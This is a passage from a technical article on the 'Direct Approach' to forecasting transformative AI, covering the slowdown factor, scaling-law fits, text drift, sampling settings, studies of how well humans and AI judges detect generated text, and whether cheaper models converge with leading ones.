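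Barnett (2023), in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, admits that scientists also propose hypotheses, design experiments and collect data. But a good, non-fraudulent paper results from those steps, so a system that reliably produces such papers must carry them out too. This argument is weaker for a text model on its own, which can describe an experiment but can't run one. Barnett agreed with critics that science takes more than good thinking. He said the method mainly predicts when models will reason reliably over long texts, and he called the step from there to transformative AI questionable.

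The length of a paper sets the k-performance that the model must reach. Epoch AI cites an analysis of 120 million papers, which averaged 8.4 pages in 2014. At 500 words per page and 0.75 words per token, that is 8.4 × 500 / 0.75 = 5,600 tokens. One critic doubted that the length of the finished text is the right measure, because a short equation can take a long chain of reasoning to find. Epoch AI's default input allows for longer texts. It is a lognormal distribution with an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, so its median is about 21,000 tokens, nearly four times the length of the average paper.

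### The slowdown factor

Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human judge responds to the same evidence as an ideal judge, only more weakly:

log of new odds = log of old odds + (sum of log-ratios) / slowdown

With a slowdown factor of 53, evidence that would move an ideal judge from even odds to 9 to 1 moves the human judge to 1.04 to 1. The human needs 53 times as many tokens to become equally confident, so the model's k-performance relative to the human is 53 times its k-performance relative to the ideal judge.

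Barnett and Besiroglu also describe a judge who weighs evidence correctly but notices only some of it. For instance, someone checking whether a picture is AI-generated might look for visible artifacts and miss differences in single pixels. A judge who notices one token in 53 gathers evidence at the same average rate as a judge with a slowdown of 53, so Barnett and Besiroglu use the slowdown formula for both.

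Sempere objected that people could notice their own slowness, estimate it and correct for it. This is true of a judge who underweights all the evidence by a factor of 53. That judge stops at what feel like odds of 9 to 1, but by then the text has supplied 53 × 2.197 = 116 nats of evidence, and the verdict is almost never wrong. After some feedback, the judge would learn that "90% sure" means "practically certain" and could start deciding much sooner. But a judge who misses 52 tokens out of 53 has nothing to correct, because verdicts at 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

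Sempere suspected that people also misread some evidence as favoring the wrong source. Recalibration can't correct these errors either. A judge who misreads 43% of tokens at random needs about 53 times as much text as an ideal judge to be right 90% of the time, according to the random-walk formula for finding the better of two models.

Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown factor. Volunteers would press a key to reveal a text one word at a time, and stop once they were 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it. They would earn rewards for speed and for being right about as often as they expected, which should train away the kind of slowness Sempere described. Comparing their token counts with an ideal judge's would give the slowdown, and repeating the test with other models would show whether it is constant. But the ideal judge's count comes from the KL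 divergence, so any error in the entropy floor would affect the result.

For its default input, Epoch AI polled its own staff instead. The poll gave a median slowdown of 53, a 15th percentile of 9.84 and an 85th percentile of 290. Epoch AI calls this perhaps the most subjective of its inputs.

A large slowdown also weakens the inference from indistinguishability to competence. If a 5,600-token paper only just fools a human judge with a slowdown of 53, it contains about 93 nats of evidence about who wrote it, and an ideal judge would have needed only 106 tokens. The inference then holds only if the differences the human missed are harmless, such as slightly unusual word choices, and not mistakes in the science, but the slowdown factor does not distinguish between the two.

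### The compute needed to write one paper

At a 10% error rate, an ideal judge needs 1.758 nats of evidence. For a model to pass as human over k tokens, its reducible loss can be at most

reducible loss = 1.758 · slowdown / k

For a 5,600-token paper and a slowdown of 53, this is about 0.017 nats per token. Model A's reducible loss is 0.100, six times as high. A's k-performance is therefore only about 930 tokens, or some 700 words, and B's is about 650 tokens. On the curve that defines A and B, the compute needed is

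compute = (1070 / 0.0166)^(1/0.155) ≈ 10^31 operations

That is about 100,000 times A's compute. With an ideal judge, which has a slowdown of 1, the answer is about 10^42. Doubling the slowdown doubles the reducible loss the model can have, which divides the compute by 2^(1/0.155), or almost 90. Doubling the required length multiplies the compute by the same factor.

| Required length, tokens | Slowdown | Reducible loss, nats per token | Compute, operations |
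|---|---|---|---|
| 5,600 (one paper) | 1 | 0.0003 | 10^42.1 |
| 5,600 | 53 | 0.017 | 10^31.0 |
| 5,600 | 106 | 0.033 | 10^29.1 |
| 21,000 (median input) | 53 | 0.004 | 10^34.7 |
| 56,000 (ten papers) | 53 | 0.002 | 10^37.5 |

The relationship between compute and k-performance is a straight line only on the logarithmic axes of Barnett and Besiroglu's chart, although they call it linear. Multiplying compute by ten multiplies k-performance by 1.43.

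To use 10^31 operations in the proportions the scaling law recommends, a developer would need a model with about 80 trillion parameters and about 20 quadrillion tokens of text. That is roughly 15,000 times as much text as Chinchilla's developers used, and the calculation assumes that this much text is available.

### From compute to dates

Epoch AI released an interactive version of the forecast in May 2023. It replaces the single values with probability distributions and repeats the calculation many times. If the required length and the slowdown are independent, these two inputs alone give an 80% interval from about 10^26 to 4 × 10^43 operations. Barnett and Besiroglu had criticized Bio Anchors for a distribution that spans over 20 orders of magnitude, but the middle 95% of this distribution spans about 27. They argue that experiments could narrow it considerably, for example by measuring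 the slowdown.

Such a wide distribution gives some probability to amounts of compute that developers had already used without producing transformative AI. To correct for this, Epoch AI treats the arrival of transformative AI as a random event that becomes more likely each year as training runs grow. It then updates on eight years without that event at 10^17 operations, two at 10^23 and one at 10^25, the size of the largest training run at the time. The update also lowers the probability of values a little above 10^25, whereas simply cutting off everything below 10^25 would leave an abrupt jump there.

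To account for the estimate being an upper bound, Epoch AI also shrinks the distribution toward 10^25 by a factor of 5/7, so that a requirement of 10^32 operations becomes 10^30.

Epoch AI forecasts the date by projecting the largest training run's effective compute, which is spending multiplied by operations per dollar and by a multiplier for better algorithms. For 2023, $61 million at 4 × 10^17 operations per dollar gives 2.4 × 10^25 operations. The predicted arrival of transformative AI is the first year in which effective compute exceeds the requirement.

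Spending initially grows by 146% to 246% a year, but it can't exceed a certain share of world output. The median limit is about 0.14%, or $165 billion in 2023. If spending tripled each year, it would reach that limit around 2030, and effective compute would then grow more slowly. This helps explain why the latest version gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, but also a 10% chance that it arrives after 2084 or not at all.

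Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, recorded the default outputs in 2023, and the research group Convergence Analysis did so in May 2024.

| Version | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadshar, 2023 | not given | 70% | 80% | 2036 |
| Convergence Analysis, May 2024 | 42% | 71% | 79% | 2033 |
| Epoch AI, latest | 57% | 85% | 91% | 2029 |

Epoch AI's list of updates explains only part of the change. In October 2023, Epoch AI raised its range for annual spending growth from 34–91% to the current one and assumed slightly faster algorithmic progress. The last entry is from March 2024, so the list doesn't explain why Convergence Analysis still got a median of 2033 two months later. Epoch AI's published specification of the simulation still has the old range for spending growth.

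Hadshar also ran the model with forecasts from a 2022 tournament, keeping the inputs for the compute requirement the same. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, expected spending to grow by only 6% to 11% a year and algorithms to improve more slowly than Epoch AI assumed. Their inputs moved the median to 2065, while those from the tournament's experts gave 2052. Spending growth made the most difference.

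With these inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 for the superforecasters and 65% for the experts. When the tournament's organizers asked them directly, the superforecasters gave 3.75% and the experts 16%. The survey defined transformative AI as AI that makes world output grow by more than 15% in a year. This demanding definition may explain some of the gap, but most of it must come from doubts about the rest of the model, including the premise that enough compute brings transformative AI immediately.

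### Sensitivity to length and slowdown

Convergence Analysis also changed the two polled inputs one at a time.

| Input | Median year |
|---|---|
| Default | 2033 |
| Slowdown between 5 and 100, instead of 6.6 and 433 | 2039 |
| Required length ten times greater | 2057 |
| Slowdown between 2 and 5 | 2076 |

The ranges are 80% intervals. Requiring the model to pass as human over ten times as much text multiplies the compute by 10^(1/0.155), or nearly 3 million, and delays the median by 24 years. Changes in the other direction had much less effect, and the earliest median that Convergence Analysis could produce was 2025. The forecast already reflects the fact that training runs of 10^25 operations hadn't produced transformative AI, so easier requirements can't bring the date forward by much. None of the values tried seemed wildly implausible to Convergence Analysis.

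### The coefficients of the scaling law

The forecast uses the Chinchilla law, L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β, which is the 2022 scaling law behind models A and B. Epoch AI lists the coefficients as a = 306, b = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The original paper has a = 406.4 and b = 410.7, with the same exponents after rounding, so 306 is probably a misprint for 406. If the simulation did use 306, the compute estimate for the one-paper case would be too low by a factor of about 2.3.

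The exponents matter far more. Epoch AI puts the standard deviation of each at 0.05. Raising both by 0.05, with a and b unchanged, lowers the one-paper requirement to 10^27 operations, and lowering both by 0.05 raises it to 10^37. This range probably overstates the uncertainty, because a fit has to match the measured losses, so different exponents would come with different values of a and b.

Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the fit in 2024. Their version is

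L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

With the best division of compute, the reducible loss is then about 2,700·C^(−0.178). The model still needs a reducible loss of 0.017 to write a paper that passes as human, but the compute needed to reach it falls from about 10^31 to about 2 × 10^29 operations. Model A's k-performance rises from 930 tokens to about 1,500.

Convergence Analysis put the new coefficients into the Python notebook that Barnett and Besiroglu published with their report. The refit leaves out five data points with unusually high losses, so Convergence Analysis also tried a version that includes them.

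| | Original law | Refit | Refit with the five points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median compute, operations | 10^36 | 10^34 | 10^33 |
| By 2030 | 10% | 19% | 24% |
| By 2050 | 43% | 62% | 69% |
| Median year | 2054 | 2044 | 2040 |

The notebook and the interactive model don't give the same results, so Convergence Analysis presents these figures as a rough guide to the size of the change, not as a new forecast. Still, better curve fitting moved the median by ten years without any new training runs.

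### Web text and scientific text

The Chinchilla law describes loss on a broad mix of text, much of it from the web. A critic asked Barnett why loss on scientific papers should follow the same law. He replied that he had used the best data available and would prefer to use a law for scientific text. Epoch AI says its estimates account for the mismatch, but doesn't give the size of the adjustment.

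The original paper provides limited evidence about scaling on scientific text. It repeats part of its analysis on another collection of web text and on computer code, and finds nearly the same best division of compute between model size and data. But that division depends only on the ratio of α to β. Halving both exponents would leave it unchanged while vastly increasing the compute needed for a scientific paper. The average loss could also keep falling because models get better at other kinds of text, with little improvement on science.

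The forecast also extends the law a long way, since a training run of 10^31 operations is about 3 billion times the size of the largest equal-compute runs used to fit it. Even a 300-fold extrapolation can leave the compute uncertain by a factor of more than 100. Sempere expected most of the forecast's uncertainty to come from whether scaling laws continue to hold, but still thought a forecast that assumes they do was worth having.

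### An upper bound

Sempere suggested describing the result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound. If the premises hold, 10^31 operations are enough for a model to write a paper that passes as human, but another kind of training might produce an equally capable system with far fewer. Epoch AI thinks the bound is unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high, as long as deep-learning models that generate text one token at a time remain the dominant approach. Barnett was less sure and warned that the bound could be far enough above the real requirement to make the method "fairly useless".

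Barnett based his estimate on how much text he judged Chinchilla could write coherently. On the running fit, Chinchilla's k-performance is about 80 tokens with a slowdown of 10 and about 400 with a slowdown of 50, so someone who thinks it can write a tweet but not a short blog post would choose a slowdown between those values. This reasoning led Barnett to a central estimate of 10^30 to 10^35 operations with 2022 algorithms, and a reasonable hard upper bound of 10^40. He still thought the method would most likely prove useless for forecasting transformative AI, but that existing forecasting models were probably worse.

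The bound depends on the judge as well as the model. If new detection software halved the slowdown of human judges, the estimated requirement would rise almost 90-fold, even with the same models. If judges are better than the estimated slowdown of 53 implies, 10^31 operations won't be enough to fool them. Only the figure for an ideal judge, 10^42, avoids assumptions about human judges, but it is too high to be of much practical use.

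An upper bound is also hard to test, because it still holds if transformative AI arrives with less compute. The clearest evidence against the argument would be a model that passes as human over the required length but can't do science. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore suggest trying the method on games such as tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, by calculating the bound for each game and comparing it with the compute used by the first programs to master it.

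Mathematics shows why the real requirement could be lower. A proof checker, a program that verifies formal proofs, accepts any valid proof, whether or not it reads like a human mathematician's. A model could therefore prove new theorems even if its writing were easy to tell from a person's. That would be consistent with an upper bound but wouldn't show how loose the bound is.

Epoch AI states its requirement in terms of 2023 algorithms, so a developer using better algorithms would need fewer operations. Epoch AI cites an estimate that computer vision algorithms have improved by 0.4 orders of magnitude, or about 2.5-fold, a year. At that rate, 10^26 operations in 2026, the amount used for model A, would be equivalent to about 1.6 × 10^27 with 2023 algorithms, which is still about 6,000 times less than the one-paper requirement.

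Some later forecasts estimate the compute requirement from measured abilities instead of loss. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) starts from tests by the evaluation organization METR of how long a coding task AI can complete, measured by the time the task would take a person. It extrapolates the trend in those results to estimate the effective compute needed to fully automate coding. Barnett had listed the lack of a link to measured abilities as one weakness of the Direct Approach. He noted that loss alone may reveal little about what a model can do, and that benchmark results might have to replace it.

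## Whether generated text and real judges behave as the formula assumes

The Direct Approach uses a model's loss on human text to predict how much of the model's writing a person must read to recognize it. This works only if the model writes as well as it predicts, and if people always use the same share of the evidence in a text. Neither assumption fits the experimental results well.

### When a model continues its own text

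When a model writes alone, it continues its own text instead of a human's, so an odd word early on affects everything that follows.

Researchers can look for this effect without knowing the human probabilities. They have the model generate text and average the negative log-probability it gives to its own tokens. This average is the entropy of the model's text, and for a perfect model it would equal the loss on human text at every position. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared the two for four early models and found that the entropy was higher for all of them. GPT-2's perplexity was 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on its own long texts, a difference of 0.95 nats per token. The smallest difference among the four models was 0.21 nats.

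They also worked out how large the difference can get. If a model's KL divergence from human text is ε per token, the chain rule gives a total of εt after t tokens. Pinsker's inequality then allows a total variation distance of up to √(εt/2) between the model's texts and human ones. The loss at step t is an average over human prefixes, while the entropy is an average over the model's own prefixes, so the two can move apart as the prefixes do. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, give the result in a simplified form:

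largest difference at step t ≈ ε + √(εt)

For A, where ε is 0.100, this bound is 1.1 nats at the 10th token and 10.1 at the 1,000th. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows an entropy of at most 11.5 nats, so the bound rules out almost nothing by the 1,000th token. The original bound, on the average over a text of T tokens, is even looser. It is √(2ε(T+1)) times slightly more than the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so for A it rules out nothing once the text has four tokens. Braverman and colleagues show that this worst-case bound can't be improved. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee stable writing, and researchers have to measure how much a given model drifts.

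Serious drift can add very little to the loss. For example, suppose A always gives a total probability of 0.1% to tokens that no human would write at that point, and writes nonsense after any of them. This adds only 0.001 nats per token to its loss, a hundredth of its estimated divergence, but 63% of its texts would turn into nonsense within 1,000 tokens.

Drift has little effect on an ideal judge, who usually decides within a few dozen tokens. With a slowdown factor of 53, though, a human judge reads about 930 tokens, and by then A's text could be much easier to recognize than at the start. The Direct Approach would then underestimate the compute needed to fool the judge, and its result would no longer be an upper bound.

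### Whether larger models drift less

Cao and colleagues measured the drift in 19 base models from four families, ranging from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems, starting from 128 tokens of human text and writing up to 1,024 tokens. The loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, but the entropy of the models' own text kept rising.

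They call the difference between entropy and loss the calibration error, and they model it as a power of model size. The fitted exponent was about −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code, so a tenfold larger model has a calibration error about 11% smaller on prose and 50% smaller on code. On the running curve, A has about 2.9 times as many parameters as B. A's reducible loss is 30% lower than B's, but with an exponent of −0.05, its calibration error is only 5% lower.

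Cao and colleagues explain the slow improvement with a toy model that learns by counting tokens. Whenever it writes a token that it saw only once in training, it produces high-entropy text from then on. In natural text, a token's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/rank^α, where the most common token has rank 1. After m training tokens, the chance of writing a token seen only once is then proportional to m^(1/α − 1). If α is close to 1, this chance hardly falls as m grows, because more training data keeps adding new rare tokens. Code has a larger α because rare tokens make up less of it.

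| Text | α | Predicted exponent | Measured, Llama 2 and Pythia | Measured, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.918 | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

The predictions are roughly right, but the researchers acknowledge that three kinds of text are too few to establish the relationship. They suspect that the newer families improve faster because their developers end training with cleaner, less varied text. The calibration error is also only indirect evidence of drift. Text can have the right entropy and still be nothing like human writing, so these results don't give a value for KL(A‖human).

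In theory, developers could remove the error without raising the loss. Braverman and colleagues prove that it disappears if developers raise the probability of every whole text to a suitable power and rescale the results to sum to 1. This would also lower the loss, but the guaranteed reduction is only about 0.004 nats per token for GPT-2's drift of 0.95 nats. The rescaling requires a sum over all possible texts, which nobody can compute. Cao and colleagues propose adjusting each token's probability according to the entropy of the text likely to follow it. They show that this takes a feasible number of steps in principle, but it needs a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary, so it isn't practical either.

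### Sampling settings and instruction tuning

Developers control drift by changing the probabilities from which the model samples. Lowering the temperature makes probable tokens even more probable. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each position, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

These settings move even a perfect model away from the true distribution. For example, if a model correctly predicts that the coin lands heads 90% of the time, a temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them, which raises the model's probability of heads to 98.8%. The entropy of the model's tosses falls from 0.325 to 0.066 nats, but its loss on the real coin rises from 0.325 to 0.452 nats.

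Cao and colleagues found the same trade-off in language models at temperatures between 0.8 and 0.95. Instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow requests, also lowered entropy and raised the loss on human text. It left the largest models with too little entropy, though the size of the effect varied between model families. This helps explain how deployed models can write long, coherent texts although base models drift. It also means a more useful model can be farther from human text than its base model. The scaling law used in the Direct Approach describes base models, so it doesn't give the loss of the models people use.

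Top-k and top-p sampling go further and give some tokens a probability of zero. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garces Arias, Sapargali and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people choose tokens that these settings exclude. Averaged over five models, the settings excluded 18% of human tokens at k = 10, and 8% at either k = 50 or p = 0.9. The excluded tokens were mostly content words, such as technical terms and names. With top-p sampling at p = 0.9, even a perfect model would exclude up to 10% of human tokens.

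A single excluded token makes KL(human‖model) infinite and, as Radvand and colleagues note, proves that the model didn't write the text. Suppose a perfect model's sampling setting excludes 8% of human tokens at every position, and an ideal judge knows the setting. The judge answers "human" at the first excluded token. Allowed tokens each slightly favor the model, because it spreads the missing 8% over them, and after 27 the odds in its favor pass 9 to 1. On human text, the judge stops after 11 tokens on average, compared with 18 for model A without truncation. So truncation, a common sampling setting, can make a perfect model easier to rule out than an untruncated imperfect one.

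Garces Arias and colleagues also tested how sampling affects detection. They generated 1.8 million texts with eight models and 53 combinations of settings, then trained simple classifiers on how predictable a text is to another model and how little it repeats short sequences of words. Beam search, which looks for the most probable text, was easiest to detect, with an average AUC of 0.997. Top-k sampling was hardest, at 0.948, and raising k from 1 to 15 lowered its AUC from 0.988 to 0.924. Model size mattered much less, and had a statistically significant effect in only one of four model families, GPT-2.

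They conclude that detectability depends mainly on sampling settings, but the choice of model matters too, even if its size doesn't. The averages for six of the models ranged from 0.945 to 0.993, about as widely as those for the sampling methods. The texts were also short, at most 256 tokens, and the open models had no more than 11 billion parameters. A judge who looks for reasoning errors might find larger models much harder to detect, but these classifiers couldn't identify such errors. Some of the texts that the classifiers found hardest to detect were gibberish, so fooling a weak judge doesn't show that a model is competent.

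### A guarantee for judges with limited computing power

The theorem by Cao and Vempala covers judges that are weaker than the ideal judge but can look for any pattern a small program can check. Such a judge receives a human-written prefix and the next k tokens, which come from either the human or the model. It answers yes or no to a fixed question, such as whether the continuation contains an arithmetic mistake. The judge's advantage, a, is the difference between how often it answers yes for the model and for the human, averaged over all positions.

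The proof uses the judge to build a better model. Suppose the judge flags 60% of the model's continuations and 10% of human ones, so that a is 0.5. The new model multiplies the probability of every flagged continuation by e^(−a) = 0.61, then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Overall, unflagged continuations become 1.31 times as likely as before and flagged ones 0.79 times as likely. Averaged over human continuations, the log-probability rises by

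0.9 · ln 1.31 + 0.1 · ln 0.79 = 0.22 nats

for each block of k tokens. To improve a whole document, the new model does this for one block after another. The first block can start at any of k positions, and Cao and Vempala choose the one for which the judge does best. They prove that the loss then falls by at least a²/(4k) per token.

For an advantage of 0.5 over 1,000 tokens, the minimum reduction is 0.00006 nats per token, about 1/700 of the loss gap between A and B. On the running curve, 0.4% more compute would lower A's loss by the same amount. The reduction can be larger, but the result shows that a low average loss is weak evidence against flaws that a judge can spot over a long passage. Pinsker's inequality rules out an advantage above 0.5 over 1,000 tokens only if a model's KL divergence is at most 0.0005 nats per token, and A's is about 200 times that.

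The same argument works without a known judge if training always finds the lowest loss possible for a given model size. Whenever a small judge can distinguish the resulting model's text from human text with an advantage above a, a slightly larger model must have a loss at least a²/(4k) lower. Loss is never negative, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens it starts at 11.5 nats at most, so for a = 0.5 and k = 1,000 this drop can happen at most about 184,000 times as the model grows. A developer who picks a size at random from ten times as many candidates therefore has at least a 90% chance of getting a model whose text no such judge can distinguish from human text with an advantage above a. The necessary size grows with k and with the size of the judge, but not with the length of the document.

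The theorem applies to recurrent networks, which read text one step at a time and carry a fixed amount of memory forward, rather than to the transformers used in current language models. Ordinary training may not find the lowest possible loss. The networks in the proof may also have running times that grow exponentially with k, which Cao and Vempala think is unavoidable for some texts, such as those that require factoring large numbers. Each test begins with a human-written prefix, so the theorem doesn't rule out drift when a model writes for much longer than k tokens.

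The result gives the Direct Approach some support. The guaranteed reduction in loss is inversely proportional to k, as is the reducible loss in the formula for an ideal judge. But the slowdown factor assumes that a limited judge needs a constant multiple of the tokens that an ideal judge needs, and the proof does not imply this.

### How well people recognize AI text

Most people can barely tell AI text from human text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews, summarizes six earlier experiments in which a total of 4,600 participants judged whether short self-descriptions were written by a person or by AI. They were right 50% to 52% of the time. In another study it summarizes, training raised accuracy only to about 55%.

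Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, reached a similar conclusion with news. Their 1,054 participants gave human-written fragments and fragments from each of six models nearly the same average rating. This is weak evidence, because models wrote about 98% of the fragments, which leaves few human ones for comparison. The reported numbers are also inconsistent. The paper states that each participant rated at least five fragments, which would give more than 5,000 ratings, but it reports 2,318.

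People get better at detecting generated text when they receive feedback. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words each. One passage in each pair came from a published text, and the other was GPT-4o's continuation of it. Participants who learned the right answer after each pair identified 65.1% correctly, compared with 55.4% for those who didn't. Without feedback, people made the most mistakes when they felt most certain. Feedback largely removed this pattern, which supports Sempere's view that judges can learn to correct their own judgments.

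Experience with language models makes a larger difference. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, tested readers on English articles of under 1,000 words, half of them written by AI. In the first experiment, with 60 articles, four readers who didn't use language models for writing caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 52% of the human ones. Five who often used them for writing caught 93% and wrongly flagged 4%, without any training. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of the study's 300 articles.

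In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 language-technology researchers and students could tell AI text from human text in nine languages. Their accuracy averaged 87.6%, but it ranged from 50.1% on Arabic tweets to 100% on several sets of news articles and other texts. Tweets are short, which probably explains part of the difference, but length can't be the only factor, since accuracy on Vietnamese Wikipedia text was just 50.7%. In most of these tests, participants saw a human text and an AI text side by side, which makes the task easier than judging one text alone.

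AI judges now do better than most people. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models single documents averaging 751 words and asked who had written each one. Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the texts written entirely by AI and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts.

### What these experiments imply about the slowdown factor

A judge's accuracy on texts of a fixed length gives a rough measure of how much evidence the judge used. Under the normal approximation used earlier for the ideal judge,

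accuracy on single texts = Φ(√(evidence/2))

accuracy on pairs = Φ(√evidence)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and the evidence is in nats per text.

In the first experiment by Russell and colleagues, the frequent users were right 94% of the time, which corresponds to about 5 nats of evidence per article. The other readers were right 52.5% of the time, which corresponds to less than 0.01 nats. They made only 240 judgments, so their true accuracy could be as high as 59%, but even that would correspond to only 0.1 nats. The frequent users therefore got at least 50 times as much evidence from the same articles. In the Czech experiment, feedback increased the evidence people used about eightfold. These ratios don't depend on how far the AI text was from human text, so no single slowdown factor can describe all human judges.

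Calculating the slowdown factor also requires the KL divergence of the texts, which these experiments didn't measure. The table shows the slowdown for an assumed divergence of 0.100 nats per token, the value for model A. It also assumes 0.75 words per token, and 1,000 words per article in the experiment by Russell and colleagues.

| Judge | Accuracy | Evidence used, nats per text | Slowdown at 0.100 nats per token |
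|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, documents of 751 words | 97% of AI texts caught, 0.01% false alarms | 16 | 6 |
| Frequent users, articles | 94% | 5 | 27 |
| Czech readers with feedback, pairs of 100-word passages | 65.1% | 0.15 | 89 |
| Czech readers without feedback, same passages | 55.4% | 0.018 | 720 |
| Other readers, articles | 52.5% | at most 0.1 | at least 1,300 |

Practiced readers fall within the range of about 10 to 290 from Epoch AI's poll, and unpracticed readers are well above it. The Gemini row is the roughest estimate because it depends on a single false alarm.

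The real divergence was probably larger, which would make the slowdowns proportionally larger. The GPT-4o texts in both experiments came from a tuned model at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable token. Garces Arias and colleagues report that about half of the tokens people write are not the ones a model rates most probable. An ideal judge who knew the prompt could therefore usually rule out the model within two or three tokens of human text, and even the frequent users would then have a slowdown in the hundreds. But the Direct Approach applies its formula to text sampled from a model's full distribution, so that figure wouldn't be the right one either.

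The experiments also don't test whether a person's slowdown stays constant as models improve. None of them compared the readers' results with the losses of the models that wrote the texts, or systematically varied the length. One result suggests that the slowdown can change abruptly. One of the frequent users caught at least 87% of the articles written by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 17% of those by OpenAI's o1-pro, and none when o1-pro was instructed to sound human. This reader had relied too much on informality as a sign of human writing. The other four still caught at least 87% of the o1-pro articles, with or without those instructions. A judge who depends on a few cues can fail as soon as a model stops producing them, even if the text still contains plenty of other evidence.

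If an AI judge has a slowdown of 6 instead of 53, the compute needed to write one paper that passes as human rises from about 10^31 to 10^37 operations. AI judges are also improving quickly. On a sample of 860 documents, Desai and colleagues found that GPT-4o, released in 2024, identified who wrote the prose with 55% accuracy, and Claude Fable 5.2 with 94%. When people wrote stories in their own words from a model's ideas, Fable still attributed the ideas to AI 98% of the time. To fool such a judge, a model would have to match people in its ideas as well as its phrasing.

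## Whether shrinking loss gaps mean converging models

Each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the one before, so a developer can outspend a rival by a growing factor and still see its lead in loss shrink. Gundlach and colleagues argue from this that models will converge in ability, with "meek" models built on small budgets approaching the best ones. The loss gap shrinks in the long run if small developers share in technical progress. Whether ability also converges depends on how it is measured, because two models can converge on one measure and move apart on another.

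### Why the loss gap peaks

Gundlach and colleagues compare a leader, whose spending on training grows every year, with a small developer who always spends $1,000. Both start by spending $1,000, which buys about 10^20 operations. Both developers' losses follow the scaling law used for models A and B, and using one law for both assumes that their models predict the same kind of text and have the same entropy floor.

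The argument also assumes that everyone benefits from technical progress. Each year, better hardware provides 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.92-fold a year with no extra spending. The leader also multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold.

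At 10^20 operations, both have a reducible loss of 0.85 nats per token. After t years, the loss gap is

gap = 0.85 · (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

The leader's term falls faster at first, which opens the gap. Once it is close to zero, the leader has little left to gain, while the small developer keeps improving. The gap is largest when the two losses are falling at the same rate, which happens when

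ln 3.92 · 3.92^(−0.155t) = ln 14 · 14^(−0.155t)

Solving for t gives

t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 · ln 3.57) = 0.658 / 0.197 = 3.3 years

By then the leader is spending 70 times as much as the small developer, and the gap is 0.20 nats per token. After ten years the leader is spending $336 million, or 336,000 times as much, and the gap has shrunk to 0.09. From then on it shrinks by about 19% a year.

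The starting budget affects the size of the peak but not its timing, and the entropy floor affects neither. The exponent does affect the timing. The refitted value of 0.178 moves the peak to 2.9 years, while an older scaling law with an exponent of 0.057 moves it to about nine. These years are counted from when the small developer's budget was enough to build a leading model. GPT-2 cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000 in 2019, so the lead over developers with that budget should have peaked in the early to mid 2020s.

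Progress can also be much less steady than the formula assumes. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. With constant growth rates, the leader's loss should fall by less each year. The acceleration is still consistent with the power law, since a new algorithm can make effective compute jump. But if the small developer doesn't get the same algorithm, a gap that had been shrinking can widen again.

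### The evidence from benchmarks

Gundlach and colleagues speculate that most abilities improve steadily as loss falls. They fitted an S-shaped curve to models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On this curve, the leader's score advantage over the small developer starts small, grows, and then shrinks, much like the loss gap. The advantage lasts longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row.

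The fit is weak evidence. Gundlach and colleagues inferred the models' losses from the Chinchilla law, using each model's size and amount of training data, rather than measuring them. No model in their data scored above 80%, so the fitted curve levels off there. The predicted success rate on a task that requires five correct answers therefore can't exceed 0.8^5, or 33%, which limits how large the leader's advantage can get.

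They also compared the best available model with the best one costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens. The gap between their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has shrunk quickly. But this is evidence about the cost of running models, not of training them. They use an estimate that the model a fixed price buys becomes effectively nine times as large each year. Training a model nine times as large, at the compute-optimal ratio of training data to parameters, takes 81 times as much compute, so customers can catch up far faster than a small developer can.

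They had to use parameter count as a rough proxy for training compute. The difference between 7-billion-parameter models and the best models seemed to be constant or growing, but they call the data inconclusive. Models of that size were at the frontier around 2023, so their theory predicts that the difference will peak around 2027 and could grow until then.

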